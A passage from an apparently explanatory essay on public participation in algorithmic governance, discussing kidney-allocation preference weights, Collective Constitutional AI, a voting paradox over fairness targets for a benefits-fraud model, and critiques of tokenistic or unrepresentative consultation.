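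Public preferences can also be hard to defend. Freedman and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, asked online volunteers which of two patients should get a kidney. Age, drinking and general health all affected the answers. The researchers turned these answers into weights and used them in a simulation, but only to choose between plans that would produce equally many transplants. This limit protected the total number of transplants, but the weights could still disadvantage heavy drinkers based on the judgement of strangers, who may have known little about addiction.

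Larger groups have since helped write instructions for language models. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. A model trained on the resulting principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's own, and did about as well on tests of ability. The company still chose which statements to use and how to turn them into training material.

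### Voting on what a system must achieve

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that people choose in advance how a system will be measured and what targets it must meet. An agency's engineers could then build the model however they liked, and the public would not have to understand regression equations to reject one that led to too many innocent people being investigated.

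Several reasonable targets can be impossible to meet together. In the two groups of claimants at the benefits office described earlier, 40 and 28 per cent had received too much money. Three citizens vote on three possible requirements, each of which would make a certain figure the same for both groups.

| | Share of flagged claimants who are overpaid | Share of overpaid claimants missed | Share of correctly paid claimants investigated |
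|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Must be equal | Must be equal | May differ |
| Ben | Must be equal | May differ | Must be equal |
| Carla | May differ | Must be equal | Must be equal |
| **Majority** | **Must be equal** | **Must be equal** | **Must be equal** |

Each citizen wants only two of the three requirements, but each requirement wins by two votes to one. Chouldechova's formula shows that a system can meet all three only if it never investigates anyone wrongly. The voters have therefore approved conditions that rule out every realistic model, which none of them asked for.

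The office could avoid this by having people vote on whole systems instead of separate targets. It might offer three models that its engineers can build, with the error figures for each group. But whoever draws up the list would have a good deal of power. If all three models are designed to find overpaid claimants, nobody can vote for one that finds underpaid claimants. Citizens would at least need the right to ask for another option and the money to have it tested.

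### Late, unrepresentative and without power

Some of the harshest critics of public participation have been people who favour it. In 1969 the American planner Sherry Arnstein published *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, which ranked eight kinds of participation by how much power citizens had. Manipulation was at the bottom, informing and consultation were in the middle, and citizen control was at the top. She considered consultation a token gesture unless officials had to act on it.

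Much participation in AI is still at that middle level. For *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado and colleagues (2023) reviewed 80 research papers and interviewed 12 researchers and practitioners. They found that most projects asked people for opinions but rarely let them decide what to build or whether to build it. In *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane and colleagues (2020) warn that companies can use such exercises to make a product look legitimate while taking people's time and knowledge without compensating them.

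Timing explains part of this. People have little to react to until a design exists, and by then changing it is expensive. The public saw the Australian draft rules about a year after the budget decision on the override, so comments on the rules could hardly have prevented that decision. British police were already using facial recognition software when the consultation on it opened. A possible remedy is to consult twice before anyone signs a contract to use a system, first on its objective and then on the error figures of a working prototype.

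The people who respond to open invitations are also often unrepresentative of those invited. Suppose the benefits office puts its threshold to an online vote. If 2 per cent of its 10,000 claimants reply, along with 40 per cent of the 500 officials, caseworkers and consultants who work in the field, 200 people from each group will have voted. The professionals then have half the votes although they are less than 5 per cent of those invited. The office could report the two groups' answers separately, or choose a panel by lot and pay its members. But if casual workers make up a fifth of claimants, a random panel of 50 claimants would include only about ten of them, which may be too few to speak up for those the model treats worst.

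*Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, grades decision processes partly by how much authority an organisation has really handed over. Handing over more authority seems an obvious way to avoid tokenism, but it also makes it more important who takes part. If the 400 answers to the online vote were binding, the professionals could block a change that most claimants wanted. If the answers were only advice, they would do less harm, because the office could see who had sent them and weigh them accordingly.

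Advice can sometimes influence a decision. Clive Grawe had no vote on the kidney committee, and neither did most of the others who objected in Dallas. But the committee had published its proposal early enough to change it, along with forecasts of who would gain and lose, and it had to defend the final rule to a board and a government department. Amsterdam's Participation Council also gave its view early, but the city did not have to drop the project when the council's members opposed it, or show that it had answered their objection before starting the pilot.
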